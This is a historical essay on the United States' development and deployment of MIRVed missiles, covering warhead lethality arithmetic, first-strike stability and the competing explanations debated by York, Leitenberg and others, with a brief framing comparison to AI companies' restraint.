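# Why the United States built MIRVs: technological momentum, bureaucratic interests and the lesson for AI companies

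## What is a MIRV, and what was decided?

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several nuclear warheads that a single missile carries and can send to separate targets. Strictly, a re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, but most writers use "MIRV" for the whole arrangement and call a missile equipped this way "MIRVed". The United States developed the idea in the early 1960s and first deployed MIRVs in 1970 on Minuteman III, a long-range missile based in underground silos. The Soviet Union followed about five years later.

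MIRVs let the United States multiply its warheads without adding missiles. In 1969 Time magazine reported that American forces could launch about 2,700 warheads and would be able to launch more than 8,000 by the mid-1970s. Critics, including scientists who had helped build the weapons, warned that this would speed up the arms race and make nuclear war more likely. The government went ahead, and historians and participants still disagree about why. People make similar arguments about whether AI companies can hold back from building systems they think are dangerous, which is one reason to get the missile history right.

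### From launch to release

Rockets push a ballistic missile only at the start of its flight. After that, the payload coasts through space and falls to earth under gravity. According to Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, the main rocket of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns for three to five minutes. During that time, a guidance computer calculates the missile's position and speed from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Those instruments cannot sense gravity, so the computer also needs a mathematical model of the earth's gravitational field. The whole flight takes about half an hour, and the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second.

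On a missile with one warhead, aiming ends when the main rocket shuts down. A MIRVed missile has one more stage, the post-boost vehicle, which engineers nicknamed the "bus". It is a small craft that carries the warheads and has its own guidance and thrusters. After the main rocket stages drop away, the bus adjusts its course until it is on a path to the first target, then releases one warhead. It makes a small correction to aim at the second target, releases another, and continues until it is empty. The warheads have no engines or steering of their own. Because each still has thousands of kilometres to coast, a change of a few metres per second at release moves its landing point by kilometres.

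The bus has little fuel, so the targets of one missile must all lie within a limited area, called the missile's footprint. Within that area, planners can send each warhead to a different place or send two to the same place along different paths. The bus can also scatter decoys or chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips).

An earlier and simpler device, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), also puts several warheads on one missile, but they fall in a fixed pattern around a single aim point. The Navy chose an MRV in 1959 for a new version of Polaris, its submarine-launched missile, according to Buchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a once-secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory. An MRV makes sense against a city because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the warhead's explosive power, or yield (roughly as the yield to the power 2/3). Three warheads of one-third the size therefore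 destroy about 1.4 times as much ground as a single big one, provided that their circles of damage do not overlap. An MRV is close to useless against three separate missile silos because it cannot put a warhead on each.

Both devices also make it harder for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to destroy incoming warheads. An ABM system has a limited number of interceptors, and if each can stop at most one warhead, an attacker who sends more warheads than there are interceptors will get some through. Multiple warheads were therefore one of several penetration aids, a term for decoys, chaff and other devices that help a warhead get past a defence.

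### Yield, accuracy and hardness

Strategists divide nuclear targets into two kinds. "Countervalue" targets, such as cities, are valuable to the enemy but pose no military threat. "Counterforce" targets are the enemy's military forces, above all its missiles. According to *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), a modest number of inaccurate warheads is enough to target cities, and more MRVs only let a country target more of them, while MIRVs combined with better accuracy make it possible to target the enemy's missiles.

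Missiles in silos are hard targets, meaning that their shelters are built to withstand blast. Engineers measure hardness by the pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi), that a silo can survive. In 1970 a typical estimate was 300 psi. By 1983 the usual figure for American Minuteman silos was 2,000 psi, and Bunn and Tsipis estimated that a half-megaton warhead (equal to 500,000 tons of TNT) had to explode within about 300 metres to destroy one.

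The accuracy needed for that is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land. With a CEP of a quarter of a mile, half the warheads miss by more than that distance, which hardly matters when the target is a city but matters a great deal when it is a silo.

Yield and CEP combine into a single measure, the lethality K:

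K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the yield in megatons and CEP is in nautical miles (one nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres). The physicist David Hafemeister derives the formula in *Science and society test VIII*, a teaching paper from the early 1980s. Close to a nuclear explosion, the pressure is proportional to the yield and inversely proportional to the cube of the distance. So the greatest distance at which a silo of a given hardness fails grows as the cube root of the yield, and the area within that distance grows as the yield to the power 2/3. The area over which the warheads scatter grows as the square of the CEP. K is the first area divided by the second, with the constants left out.

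Herbert York, a physicist who had been the first director of Livermore and later the Pentagon's research chief, used this relation when he testified to senators on whether American MIRVs could threaten Soviet silos (York 1970, *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*). Defenders of MIRVs pointed out that the warheads on the big Soviet SS-9 missile had about 25 times the yield of a Minuteman warhead and 100 times that of a warhead on Poseidon, the new submarine missile. York replied that three times the accuracy makes up for a factor of 25 in yield, and 4.6 times the accuracy for a factor of 100.

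The formula supports his claim. Cutting the CEP to a third multiplies K by 3², or 9. Cutting the yield by a factor of 25 divides K by 25^(2/3), or about 8.5, so the gain slightly outweighs the loss. In the second case, the gain is a factor of 21.2 and the loss a factor of 21.5. Hafemeister shows that accuracy also matters more than yield for small changes. For a large Soviet warhead attacking a Minuteman silo, a 10 per cent improvement in CEP raises the chance of destruction by about 11 per cent, while a 10 per cent increase in yield raises it by less than 4 per cent.

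To get from K to the chance that one warhead destroys one silo, Hafemeister uses a second formula, in which H is the hardness of the silo in psi:

P = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 × H^(2/3)))

York told the senators that a 200-kiloton Minuteman warhead with a CEP of an eighth of a mile had a 95 per cent chance of destroying a 300 psi silo, and that a 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead with a CEP of a sixteenth of a mile had the same chance. Hafemeister's formula gives similar figures of 89 and 97 per cent. But nobody in the public debate credited American missiles with that accuracy in 1970. The common figure was a quarter of a mile, which reduces the formula's results to about 43 per cent for the Minuteman warhead and 20 per cent for the Poseidon one.

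So the first American MIRVs were mediocre weapons against a 300 psi silo, and how much they threatened the Soviet Union depended on what one expected of guidance engineers over the next few years. York's view was that a conservative Soviet planner had to expect a lot. Accuracy relative to range had improved 400-fold in the 25 years since the German V-2, and another factor of two or four would turn the Minuteman warhead, and then even the small Poseidon one, into a silo-destroyer. (Older Soviet silos were weaker anyway. By one estimate, about a thousand of those built before 1970 could stand no more than 100 psi.)

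Several small warheads have far less total yield than one large warhead that takes up the same missile payload. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, a short guide to Buchonnet's history, puts a Minuteman III warhead at roughly 170 kilotons, against 1.2 megatons for the single warhead of Minuteman I. But a warhead can destroy at most one silo however large it is, so beyond a certain point extra yield is wasted. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared for Congress ten 50-kiloton warheads with one ten-megaton warhead, which has twenty times their combined yield. The ten small warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected military targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

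### One hundred silos on each side

Critics worried most about how MIRVs would affect a crisis. Suppose, for example, that two countries each have 100 missiles in 100 silos, and that each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. That figure is realistic for a later period. Bunn and Tsipis calculated 63 per cent for an accurate Soviet warhead of the early 1980s against a Minuteman silo.

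With one warhead per missile, a country that attacks must fire all 100 of its missiles to cover all 100 silos. On average it destroys 60. It then has no missiles left, and its victim has 40 to retaliate with.

If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can send two to each silo, using 200 warheads from 67 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. So the attack destroys 84 silos on average, and the attacker still has 33 missiles in reserve.

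| Attack | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead per missile, one per silo | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Three warheads per missile, one per silo | 34 | 60 | 66 | 40 |
| Three warheads per missile, two per silo | 67 | 84 | 33 | 16 |

In the first row, the country that waits ends up with more missiles than the country that fires, so neither has a reason to go first. With three warheads per missile, the country that strikes first finishes with 33 missiles and the other with 16. Each government can work this out and knows that the other can too. This is dangerous even if neither wants a war, because in a crisis each might think the other is about to fire.

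The exchange ratio, the number of enemy missiles destroyed for each missile fired, was 0.6 in the first case and about 1.25 in the last. If the attacker sends one warhead to each silo, the ratio is the number of warheads per missile times the chance that each succeeds, so at 60 per cent, two warheads per missile are enough to push it above one. Potter (1977) found this argument in a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that worked for the Pentagon, written before the Pentagon had decided to build any MIRVs. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds that a MIRVed missile is also a better target, because an attacker can destroy three warheads in one silo instead of one.

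That gives the owner of such missiles a motive to fire them early. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) uses the customary phrase for this, "use them or lose them", though it goes on to dispute how much weight the argument deserves. York feared that both sides would end up with a policy of launch on warning, firing as soon as radars or satellites reported an attack, so that the incoming warheads would hit empty silos. He estimated the time available at between a few minutes and 20, too short for anyone to check whether the signal was a false alarm, so American safety would depend partly on the quality of Soviet computers.

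Real attacks would be much less predictable than the example. Some missiles would fail. When Bunn and Tsipis assumed that three in four would work, their estimate of the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads fell from 86 to 72 per cent. If a map misplaces a whole missile field, or an unexpected wind blows over it, every warhead sent there misses in the same direction, and the misses no longer average out. The first explosion can also destroy or deflect the second warhead, which specialists call fratricide. For such reasons, Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders in 1983 could not have been reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American silo force.

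The example's biggest omission is that silos held only part of the arsenal. Land-based missiles made up about a quarter of American strategic forces by 1983, and the rest was on bombers and on submarines, which an attacker could not find. A Soviet first strike that destroyed every silo would still have met a devastating reply. This weakens the example a good deal as a prediction of what a sane government would do, but less as an account of what planners would worry about, because planners on each side tended to assume that the other's weapons would work well. Calculations of this type were central to the 1969 American debate about defending missile silos, in which experts reached quite different estimates of how many Minutemen would survive an attack. Davis and Schilling (1973) later set out to reconstruct the experts' calculations in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*.

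### A string of decisions

It is natural to ask when the United States decided to build MIRVs, but there was no single moment. The programme went through these steps:

- **1962.** Scientists and engineers discuss the MIRV idea widely. The Air Force's new Mark 12 re-entry vehicle is already in development, without independent aiming.
- **June 1964.** The Pentagon authorises the next phase of the Mark 12, still as an MRV.
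- **Autumn 1964.** In its annual budget review, the Pentagon approves development of a MIRVed Mark 12 for Minuteman. In November it tells the Navy to include MIRV in its next submarine missile, soon renamed Poseidon.
- **1966.** The Pentagon decides to enlarge the third stage of Minuteman, because the existing missile cannot lift a useful MIRV payload. The result is Minuteman III.
- **August 1968.** Flight tests of Minuteman III and Poseidon begin.
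- **June 1970.** Minuteman III enters service.
- **1971.** Poseidon enters service.
- **1974 or 1975.** The Soviet Union deploys its first MIRVed ICBMs. Its first MIRVed submarine missiles follow in 1978.

These dates are uncertain. The account of the 1964 budget review comes from Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s. Buchonnet puts the choice of MIRV for Minuteman slightly earlier, in mid-1964, dates the formal go-ahead to April 1965, and thinks the real design work began only with the bigger third stage in 1966. Leitenberg gives 1975 for the first Soviet MIRVs in one place and "1974 (or 1975)" in another.

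More importantly, the steps were choices about different things. In 1964 officials were choosing what to develop, though the Air Force, the Navy and the Secretary of Defense disagreed about the reasons. In 1970 the government was choosing whether to put finished weapons into silos, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union had opened and critics had called for a halt. Leitenberg rightly insists on this distinction between development and deployment, because an explanation can fit one decision but not another. For example, money already spent by 1970 cannot explain an order given in 1964, when little had been spent on the programme.

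There are five competing explanations for why the United States built MIRVs. In *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), York traced the weapon to so many separate lines of engineering that he doubted whether any administrative order could have stopped it. Critics call this view the technological imperative. The action-reaction explanation, which York had also given to the senators in 1970, is that the United States built MIRVs in response to the ABM system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. The bureaucratic explanation is that MIRV went ahead because the Air Force, the Navy and the civilian leadership of the Pentagon each had a different use for it. Others point to contracts and sunk costs, and argue that by the late 1960s too many firms, laboratories and careers depended on the programme for anyone to cancel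 it. In the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that successive administrations deliberately sought the power to destroy hard targets, because they believed that without it the nuclear balance would seem to tilt towards Moscow and allies would lose confidence in American protection.

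## Did the technology make MIRV inevitable?

York doubted that any order could have stopped MIRV because engineers had developed several of its parts for other purposes, in organisations that had little to do with one another. Some of that work began before anyone had thought of aiming one missile's warheads at separate targets. These scattered origins are the main evidence for the technological imperative, the claim that people will build any weapon they can, whatever the reasons for or against it.

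### Where the parts came from

The idea of putting several warheads on one missile grew out of work on missile defence. In 1955 the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether an interceptor could hit an incoming warhead. York told the senators in 1970 that Bell's engineers concluded it could, if the warheads were simple and arrived one at a time, and that work on Nike Zeus began late in 1956. Other engineers were already thinking about how to beat such a system. According to Buchonnet, the first proposals for using decoys and for breaking the spent booster into fragments date to 1955. Two years later, engineers at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile, considered loading it with several warheads or decoys.

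The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian leadership of the Pentagon, then set up a committee to decide whether missile designers needed to take defences seriously. The committee reported in early 1958 that they did, and it listed the available methods: decoys, chaff, tank fragments, warheads that reflect less radar, nuclear explosions that black out the defender's radar, and multiple warheads. Most of these confuse the defender, but multiple warheads work even if the defender's radar tracks everything perfectly, because the defender runs out of interceptors.

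Multiple warheads gained favor partly because a rival technology, decoys, failed. The Air Force tried for years to make decoys work. The atmosphere slows a light object sooner than a heavy one, so to fool a radar close to the target, a decoy must behave almost exactly like a warhead while weighing a fraction as much. Engineers never managed this for Minuteman, and the first Minuteman IIIs went into service without decoys. A 1963 study that Buchonnet quotes had already found that extra warheads were worth more than decoys unless the defender could intercept many hundreds or even thousands of objects.

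Minuteman was a small missile and could carry several warheads only if each was light. The National Security Archive calls the small thermonuclear warhead a necessary condition for multiple warheads on Minuteman, and the weapons laboratories influenced the design early. In late 1962 the Pentagon had an estimate from Livermore of the yield it could expect from a warhead of any given weight between 1965 and 1970. Analysts at the Aerospace Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, took the laboratories' data and chose the best size for a re-entry vehicle that would fly in groups. According to Buchonnet, they arrived at essentially the weight and yield of the Mark 12 that the Air Force later deployed. The Pentagon was only then turning to an MRV for Minuteman, and it would not choose a MIRV for another year and a half. (Buchonnet was writing for Livermore, so he had some reason to give the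 laboratories their due.)

Small warheads have to land close to their targets, and engineers had further to go on accuracy. A bus has to calculate its position and speed before every release, which takes an onboard computer and very stable gyroscopes. In 1964 the Pentagon brought together staff from a research institute, contractors, the services and the Atomic Energy Commission for PEN-X, a seven-month review of future missile payloads. Its guidance specialists thought that three Mark 12 warheads would be useful mainly against soft targets, those not protected against blast, but that better instruments could let them attack hard targets by the early 1970s. If the instruments performed as designed, they wrote, "a whole new set of options becomes available". Planners also needed to know where the targets were. In 1963 American intelligence knew of about 70 Soviet launch pads, and its coordinates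 for nine in ten of them could be off by 600 metres to nearly two kilometres. Analysts hoped that satellite surveillance would cut the error to about 230 metres.

The bus came largely out of the space programme. An early ancestor was Able-Star, an upper stage for the Thor rocket and the first spacecraft whose main engine could shut down and restart in flight. Buchonnet's appendix reproduces an account of Able-Star from the November 1973 article *Multiple Warhead Missiles*. Able-Star first flew in April 1960. Two months later it carried two satellites into orbit on one launch and separated them with a compressed spring, which added half a metre per second to the smaller one's speed. In 1963 an Atlas-Agena rocket did the harder job of putting two satellites 180 degrees apart in orbits more than 100,000 kilometres up.

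Transtage, the upper stage of the much larger Titan III, came closest to a MIRV bus. Its designers had no particular mission in mind for it. On 16 June 1966 it carried eight communications satellites of about 45 kilograms each. It coasted to the right height, pushed one satellite off with springs, fired small thrusters to change its speed a little, and released the next, repeating this until all eight were in slightly different orbits. The last left three minutes after the first. The 1973 article describes this sequence as comparable in almost every respect to what a MIRV bus does.

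Releasing a warhead takes much more precision than releasing a satellite, though. It hardly matters if a communications satellite ends up a few kilometres from its planned position. But if a warhead leaves the bus with an error of half a metre per second, about the push of the Able-Star spring, it drifts roughly 700 metres off in 25 minutes of coasting. That is more than the quarter-mile miss commonly assumed for American missiles in 1970. The satellite builders showed that one rocket could release several objects in turn, but others had to make the releases accurate enough for warheads.

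### York's argument

York told the senators that in the early years American engineers, including his former colleagues, had mostly been competing with each other. The designers of American defences challenged the designers of American missiles, who responded with a challenge of their own. York thought this competition mattered more in the early development of MIRV than careful analysis of the military problem or Soviet provocation. Aiming the warheads separately gave the attacker more flexibility and made the defender's problem harder. It was also more complicated and expensive, which York said made it, for the engineers, "a still better means of displaying their technological virtuosity".

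York named no engineer who wanted MIRV for that reason, and such a motive would be hard to check. There is good documentary evidence for the contest itself. In 1961 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee noted that, without conclusive intelligence about Soviet defences, analysts were using the capabilities of Nike Zeus as their model of the Soviet threat. Americans working on offence were therefore preparing to beat an American defence. Some people had worked on both problems. Jack Ruina sat on the 1958 committee that listed ways to get past a missile defence. By May 1960 he was an assistant director in the Pentagon's research office, responsible for air defence, and he told Congress that Nike Zeus was not worth deploying, partly because an enemy could saturate it with decoys "or perhaps even true warheads".

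But the contest could also slow MIRV down. When American laboratories learned to build bombs that gave off different and more penetrating radiation, the Pentagon assumed that the Soviet Union would do the same and put such bombs on its interceptors. Engineers then had to redesign the Mark 12 to survive them. This happened several times, and Buchonnet lists it among the reasons MIRVs entered service late. The Americans were also responding to Soviet work. The Soviet Union carried out nuclear tests connected with missile defence in October 1961, and York himself thought that by 1965 Soviet progress had become the reason for deploying MIRVs.

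In his 1973 report for SIPRI, York drew the broader conclusion that the United States would have ended up with MIRVs at the beginning of the 1970s in any case. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes this conclusion in full. Several military programmes with quite different purposes had each developed something that MIRV needed, and people and ideas moved between them. If an administrator had blocked one programme, York argued, the work would have continued "along alternative but unpredictable paths". He thought the arguments for deployment were just as abundant, and that several of them would apparently have been enough on their own.

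Parts of the record fit this well. Buchonnet credits several independent "inventors" with important contributions to the MIRV concept in late 1962 and early 1963. The idea also moved between the services. Harvey Sapolsky, whose history of the Polaris programme Leitenberg quotes, writes that an Air Force contractor proposed separately aimed warheads in the summer of 1964, just as the Navy was beginning to define a successor to Polaris.

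The Mark 18, a 1965 plan to put seven re-entry vehicles of about 68 kilograms each on a single Minuteman, is an even better example of work continuing despite a barrier. The Pentagon never authorised it, but in June 1970 a new study of small re-entry vehicles began under a different name. When that ended in 1973, another followed, called Pave Pepper, which aimed to put seven small re-entry vehicles on Minuteman III. It was still running when Buchonnet wrote in 1976.

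Work by Potter and Buchonnet also supports York's view that MIRV did not depend on any one argument. Potter found that its defenders had presented it variously as a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, a hedge against Soviet defences, a tool in the domestic fight over ABM and a bargaining chip. Buchonnet judged that either getting past defences or having more warheads would probably have been reason enough for the United States to adopt MIRV.

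According to SIPRI's summary of York's report, political leaders could prevent the development of most major weapons at any stage if they were strong enough and willing to overcome domestic pressure. The summary describes MIRV as a special case, so closely tied to the arms race that governments might be unable to control it without slowing the whole race.

### Means and reasons

Milton Leitenberg's study, published about a decade after York's, criticizes it directly. Leitenberg calls York's conclusion an archetypal example of the technological imperative, which he takes to mean that once a capability exists, deployment is the only possible outcome. York was writing about one weapon and used the word "unlikely", so Leitenberg is to some extent arguing against a stronger claim than York made. Most of his objections still apply to York's actual claim.

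Leitenberg starts with Transtage, a satellite dispenser. York gave it five and a half pages of a 24-page report, compared with three for Poseidon and a little over two for Minuteman III, yet he stressed that nobody had developed it to meet a weapons requirement. Leitenberg accepts that Transtage may have helped people who wanted to show that MIRV was feasible, but he denies that it caused anything. He sums up his position as "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons." By 1964 the Pentagon was explicitly asking for missiles that could each strike several targets, and its planners had counted more targets than they had Minutemen as early as 1961 and 1962. Without that demand, Leitenberg sees no reason why Transtage should have led to a deployed MIRV by 1970 or later.

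The dates support him, because officials chose MIRV before the technology was ready. Transtage released its eight satellites in June 1966, about two years after the Pentagon had chosen MIRV for Minuteman and three months after it had authorised Minuteman III. The missile's history is stronger evidence. The Pentagon first meant to put MIRV on Minuteman II, but that missile turned out to be too small. The extra weight would have cut its range, and the payload would have bulged out over the stage beneath it, a shape engineers called a "hammerhead". So the Pentagon paid for a bigger third stage. If engineers had been looking for a use for finished hardware, they would hardly have picked a missile that could not carry it properly.

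Leitenberg argues that York's conclusion is misleading, citing histories of the decisions by Sapolsky, R. L. Tammen and the political scientist Ted Greenwood, whose *Making the MIRV* (1975) studies the Pentagon's decision making. He complains that York referred to none of the three and gave none of their detail about how officials made their choices. This is a little unfair in Greenwood's case, because his study first appeared in August 1973, the same month as York's report. But Leitenberg has a point on the substance. York's report is mostly about hardware, and York was, as Leitenberg puts it, "relatively discreet" about the military requirements he mentioned, especially the wish to attack Soviet forces.

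Leitenberg also objects that York treated development and deployment as a single step. York's last sentence refers to "MIRVs developed on ICBMs at the beginning of the 1970s". Leitenberg thinks this is a misprint for "deployed", but says that either way York writes as though the government never had to decide whether to deploy what it had developed. The Pentagon did sometimes describe deployment as a choice. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told a House committee in 1969 that MIRV was a "hedge". Foster linked its future to what arms talks and Soviet deployments might show about whether Moscow was trying to protect its cities.

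Yet Leitenberg writes that the Nixon administration never considered leaving MIRVs undeployed. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled that even after the 1972 agreement with Moscow had removed the threat of Soviet missile defences, "We did not really consider giving them up." This is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's insistence that deployment was a separate and important decision. If nobody in government weighed the alternative, the result looks from the outside much as York said it would. Leitenberg's partial answer is that if officials already intended to deploy MIRVs when they paid to develop them, political decisions matter more, not less. This is a fair reading of 1964, but it partly concedes that deployment in 1970 was not a separate decision.

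Leitenberg's remaining evidence comes from the Soviet Union, which at the beginning of the 1960s launched a second craft from a satellite already orbiting the earth on its early Venus probes. He regards this as a rudimentary counterpart to Transtage. This technique did not lead Soviet engineers to MIRVs, which they deployed only in the mid-1970s, although he thinks the Soviet weapons programme had on several occasions shown signs of a stronger technological imperative than the American one. American officials expected the first Soviet MIRVs in 1971, about three years too early.

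The comparison proves less than Leitenberg suggests. Sending one probe off from orbit is much less demanding than placing several warheads accurately, and Soviet missiles lacked other things that a MIRV needs. A table of Soviet missiles in his own study lists on-board digital computers only for the generation that began to enter service in 1974, which was also the first to carry MIRVs. According to the same table, those missiles were accurate to about a quarter of a nautical mile or better, while their predecessors managed half a mile at best. Soviet engineers may therefore have been waiting for better guidance, in which case the delay is weak evidence about whether they could resist a weapon that was ready to build. The Venus probes do show that a satellite dispenser is not enough to produce a MIRV. York could have agreed, since he thought that several lines of engineering had to come together.

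Leitenberg thinks people like the technological imperative as an explanation because it is politically "cleaner", since nobody has to admit to wanting to hit more targets or to be able to destroy Soviet missiles. He thinks it is also more comfortable for supporters of arms control, who would otherwise have to argue with officials who knew what they were doing and wanted the opposite. He is probably partly right, but the explanation could still be true even if people find it convenient.

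### What one refusal could have done

In its strong form, the technological imperative means that the United States had to deploy MIRVs once it could build them. That is very hard to believe, because the Pentagon turned down a good deal of what its engineers offered. Bell's engineers judged missile defence feasible in 1955, but around 1960 the government was refusing to fund deployment of Nike Zeus. The Air Force dropped its plan to move Minuteman missiles around on railway cars. In January 1968 the Pentagon cancelled the Mark 17, a heavier companion to the Mark 12, after a development contract and a partial nuclear test, because it judged the yield too small an advance on an older warhead. Even when it deployed MIRVs, the Pentagon put them on only 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

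York could accept all of this, because he claimed only that blocking one route to MIRV would have left others open. But the routes were less separate than he suggested. The Air Force and the Navy both needed warheads from the weapons laboratories and money from the Secretary of Defense, so a secretary who opposed MIRVs could have refused both services at once. The Pentagon approved both programmes in the same budget review in autumn 1964. Its research office, which York had once run, was powerful enough in December 1962 to interrupt the bidding on the Mark 12 and redirect the programme.

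The satellite programme could not have done the MIRV engineers' work for them. In 1966 some Mark 12 reentry vehicles spun so fast during test flights that they broke up in the atmosphere, and engineers had to find and correct a problem that no satellite launch would have exposed.

The evidence does support a weaker claim, that someone would have proposed MIRV sooner or later. The independent inventors of 1962 and 1963 are good evidence for it, and Leitenberg nearly concedes it. He writes that if the United States had deployed MIRVs anyway in the long run, the most likely reason is that someone would eventually have proposed the same military requirements that existed by 1964. He and York therefore agree that the idea would have come up again, but disagree about whether to blame the technology or the people who wanted more warheads. Buchonnet comes close to a compromise, writing that deployment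 "becomes imperative" only when the needs to get past defences and to cover many targets exist together with the space technology.

Satellite engineers had their own reasons to keep improving restartable stages, so a MIRV would probably have become easier to build each year the Pentagon went without one. A secretary of defense could have turned it down in 1964, but his successors would have had to keep turning it down, probably in the face of new proposals from the same laboratories and contractors.

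## Was MIRV a response to Soviet weapons?

According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the most widespread belief about the weapon is that the United States developed it to get past a Soviet missile defence. If so, the officials who approved MIRV in 1964 were responding to Soviet actions, and the ambitions of American engineers mattered little. The action-reaction explanation applies the same idea to the whole arms race. Its best-known statement comes from Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense when the Pentagon chose MIRV.

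### McNamara's speech and York's spiral

McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, said the purpose of American nuclear forces was assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. He said planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about the enemy when working out how many weapons this took.

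If both governments plan this way, each will respond to the other's weapons, often before they exist. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes a speech in which McNamara said that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said it fuelled the arms race.

McNamara's example was an American ABM system. In *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), he said that a heavy defence covering the whole country would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. In late 1966, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he had already predicted that the Soviet Union "would be forced to react", leaving the United States no safer from attack and no better protected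 if one came. In June 1967 he had also explained the idea to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

Yet McNamara used the San Francisco speech to announce a lighter American ABM system, meant to stop Chinese missiles. He also described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which people press from many directions to buy far more of a weapon than is prudent once it works well. He did not say whether this momentum or fear of the enemy was the more important cause.

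In April 1970 York testified that MIRV was a case of action and reaction. Soviet leaders had boasted since 1962 that they had solved the problem of missile defence, and by 1965, York said, their progress in building an ABM system had compelled the United States to deploy MIRVs as the one certain way of getting through. The Soviet Union then began developing multiple warheads for its large SS-9 missile, a programme York called "probably stimulated by our program". In 1969 American defence officials cited the SS-9 as the reason for Safeguard, an ABM system to protect Minuteman silos. York called this sequence, from a Soviet ABM to an American one, one full turn around the spiral.

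To illustrate the first part of the spiral, York told the senators that the Soviet Union had deployed about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow, and that the United States was going to add about 5,000 warheads to those already aimed at the Soviet Union. Even if every interceptor worked, which he doubted, they could stop 70 of the 5,000, or about one in 71. He thought the Moscow defence must rank among the most counterproductive moves in history.

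York also explained why interceptors can lead an adversary to build so many warheads, using the example of an American defence against 50 to 100 Chinese missiles. Each interceptor protects only a small part of a country, and China could aim all its missiles at one place. The United States would therefore need many times as many interceptors as China had missiles, and many thousands if the Chinese used good decoys or multiple warheads. To be sure of retaliating after an American first strike, a Soviet planner facing all those interceptors would want far more warheads than the United States had interceptors, and so far more than the thousand or so the Soviet Union already had.

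This argument is good for a defence that covers a whole country but less convincing for one that covered Moscow. In San Francisco McNamara had said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, that 400 of them would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that the forces already had devices to get through Soviet defences. Many of the 2,200 weapons were on bombers, which an ABM system cannot stop. Seventy interceptors hardly changed what these forces could do. York took the gap between 70 interceptors and 5,000 warheads to show how powerfully an ABM system can speed up an arms race, but one would expect the same gap if Washington wanted the warheads for some other reason.

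### What officials told Congress

In 1968 the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, asked the Pentagon whether it had developed MIRV in response to the ABM system around Moscow, whose interceptors NATO called Galosh. Mansfield was already worried about arms spirals, and Time's *The Missing Card* reported that he opposed a thick American ABM defence because it might start a new one.

Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said MIRV was "not entirely" a response to Soviet weapons. Planners working on the Minuteman II force in 1961 and 1962 had found that they had more targets than missiles. The original reason for MIRV, Foster said, was that splitting the payload would let them cover the targets with fewer missiles. The Pentagon then found that the idea would work equally well against an ABM system.

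In March 1969, Senator Claiborne Pell suggested to Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, that MIRV was the American response to Galosh. Laird said that he would like to agree but could not. He had worked on the defence budget as a congressman, and Congress had been paying for MIRV research before it knew that the Soviets were deploying anything around Moscow.

*The Origin of MIRV* treats these two answers as very strong evidence that penetrating a defence was not the driving force. Laird's answer should be discounted somewhat, because the Nixon administration wanted its own ABM system. If the United States had built MIRVs in response to a Soviet ABM, senators could expect Moscow to respond to an American ABM in the same way, so it suited Laird to say that it had not. Foster had less to gain from his answer, because a weapon for covering more targets sounds more threatening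 than one for getting past a defence.

But Foster also cited Soviet defenses. In 1969 he told a House committee that the United States had to hedge against Galosh or something better appearing around a number of cities. He worried too about the Tallinn system, a network of anti-aircraft missiles that he thought the Soviets could convert to shoot down warheads. Krepon, who collected this testimony, found that some people in the debate contradicted themselves. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if there were no ABM systems. A treaty had limited ABM systems two years earlier, yet the United States was already deploying MIRVs.

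Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who supported ABM, argued in Senate testimony in 1969 that an attacker can overwhelm interceptors with MRVs, a simpler device whose warheads all fall around one point. Aiming the warheads separately matters if the targets are far apart, so he concluded that MIRVs were "a reaction to dispersed, vulnerable targets". The history of the Mark 12 supports him, because the Pentagon was already developing it as an MRV when it switched the design to MIRV in 1964. Ronald Tammen likewise concluded in his 1973 book on MIRV that planners devised it in 1962 and 1963 as a cheap way for the missile force to cover more targets.

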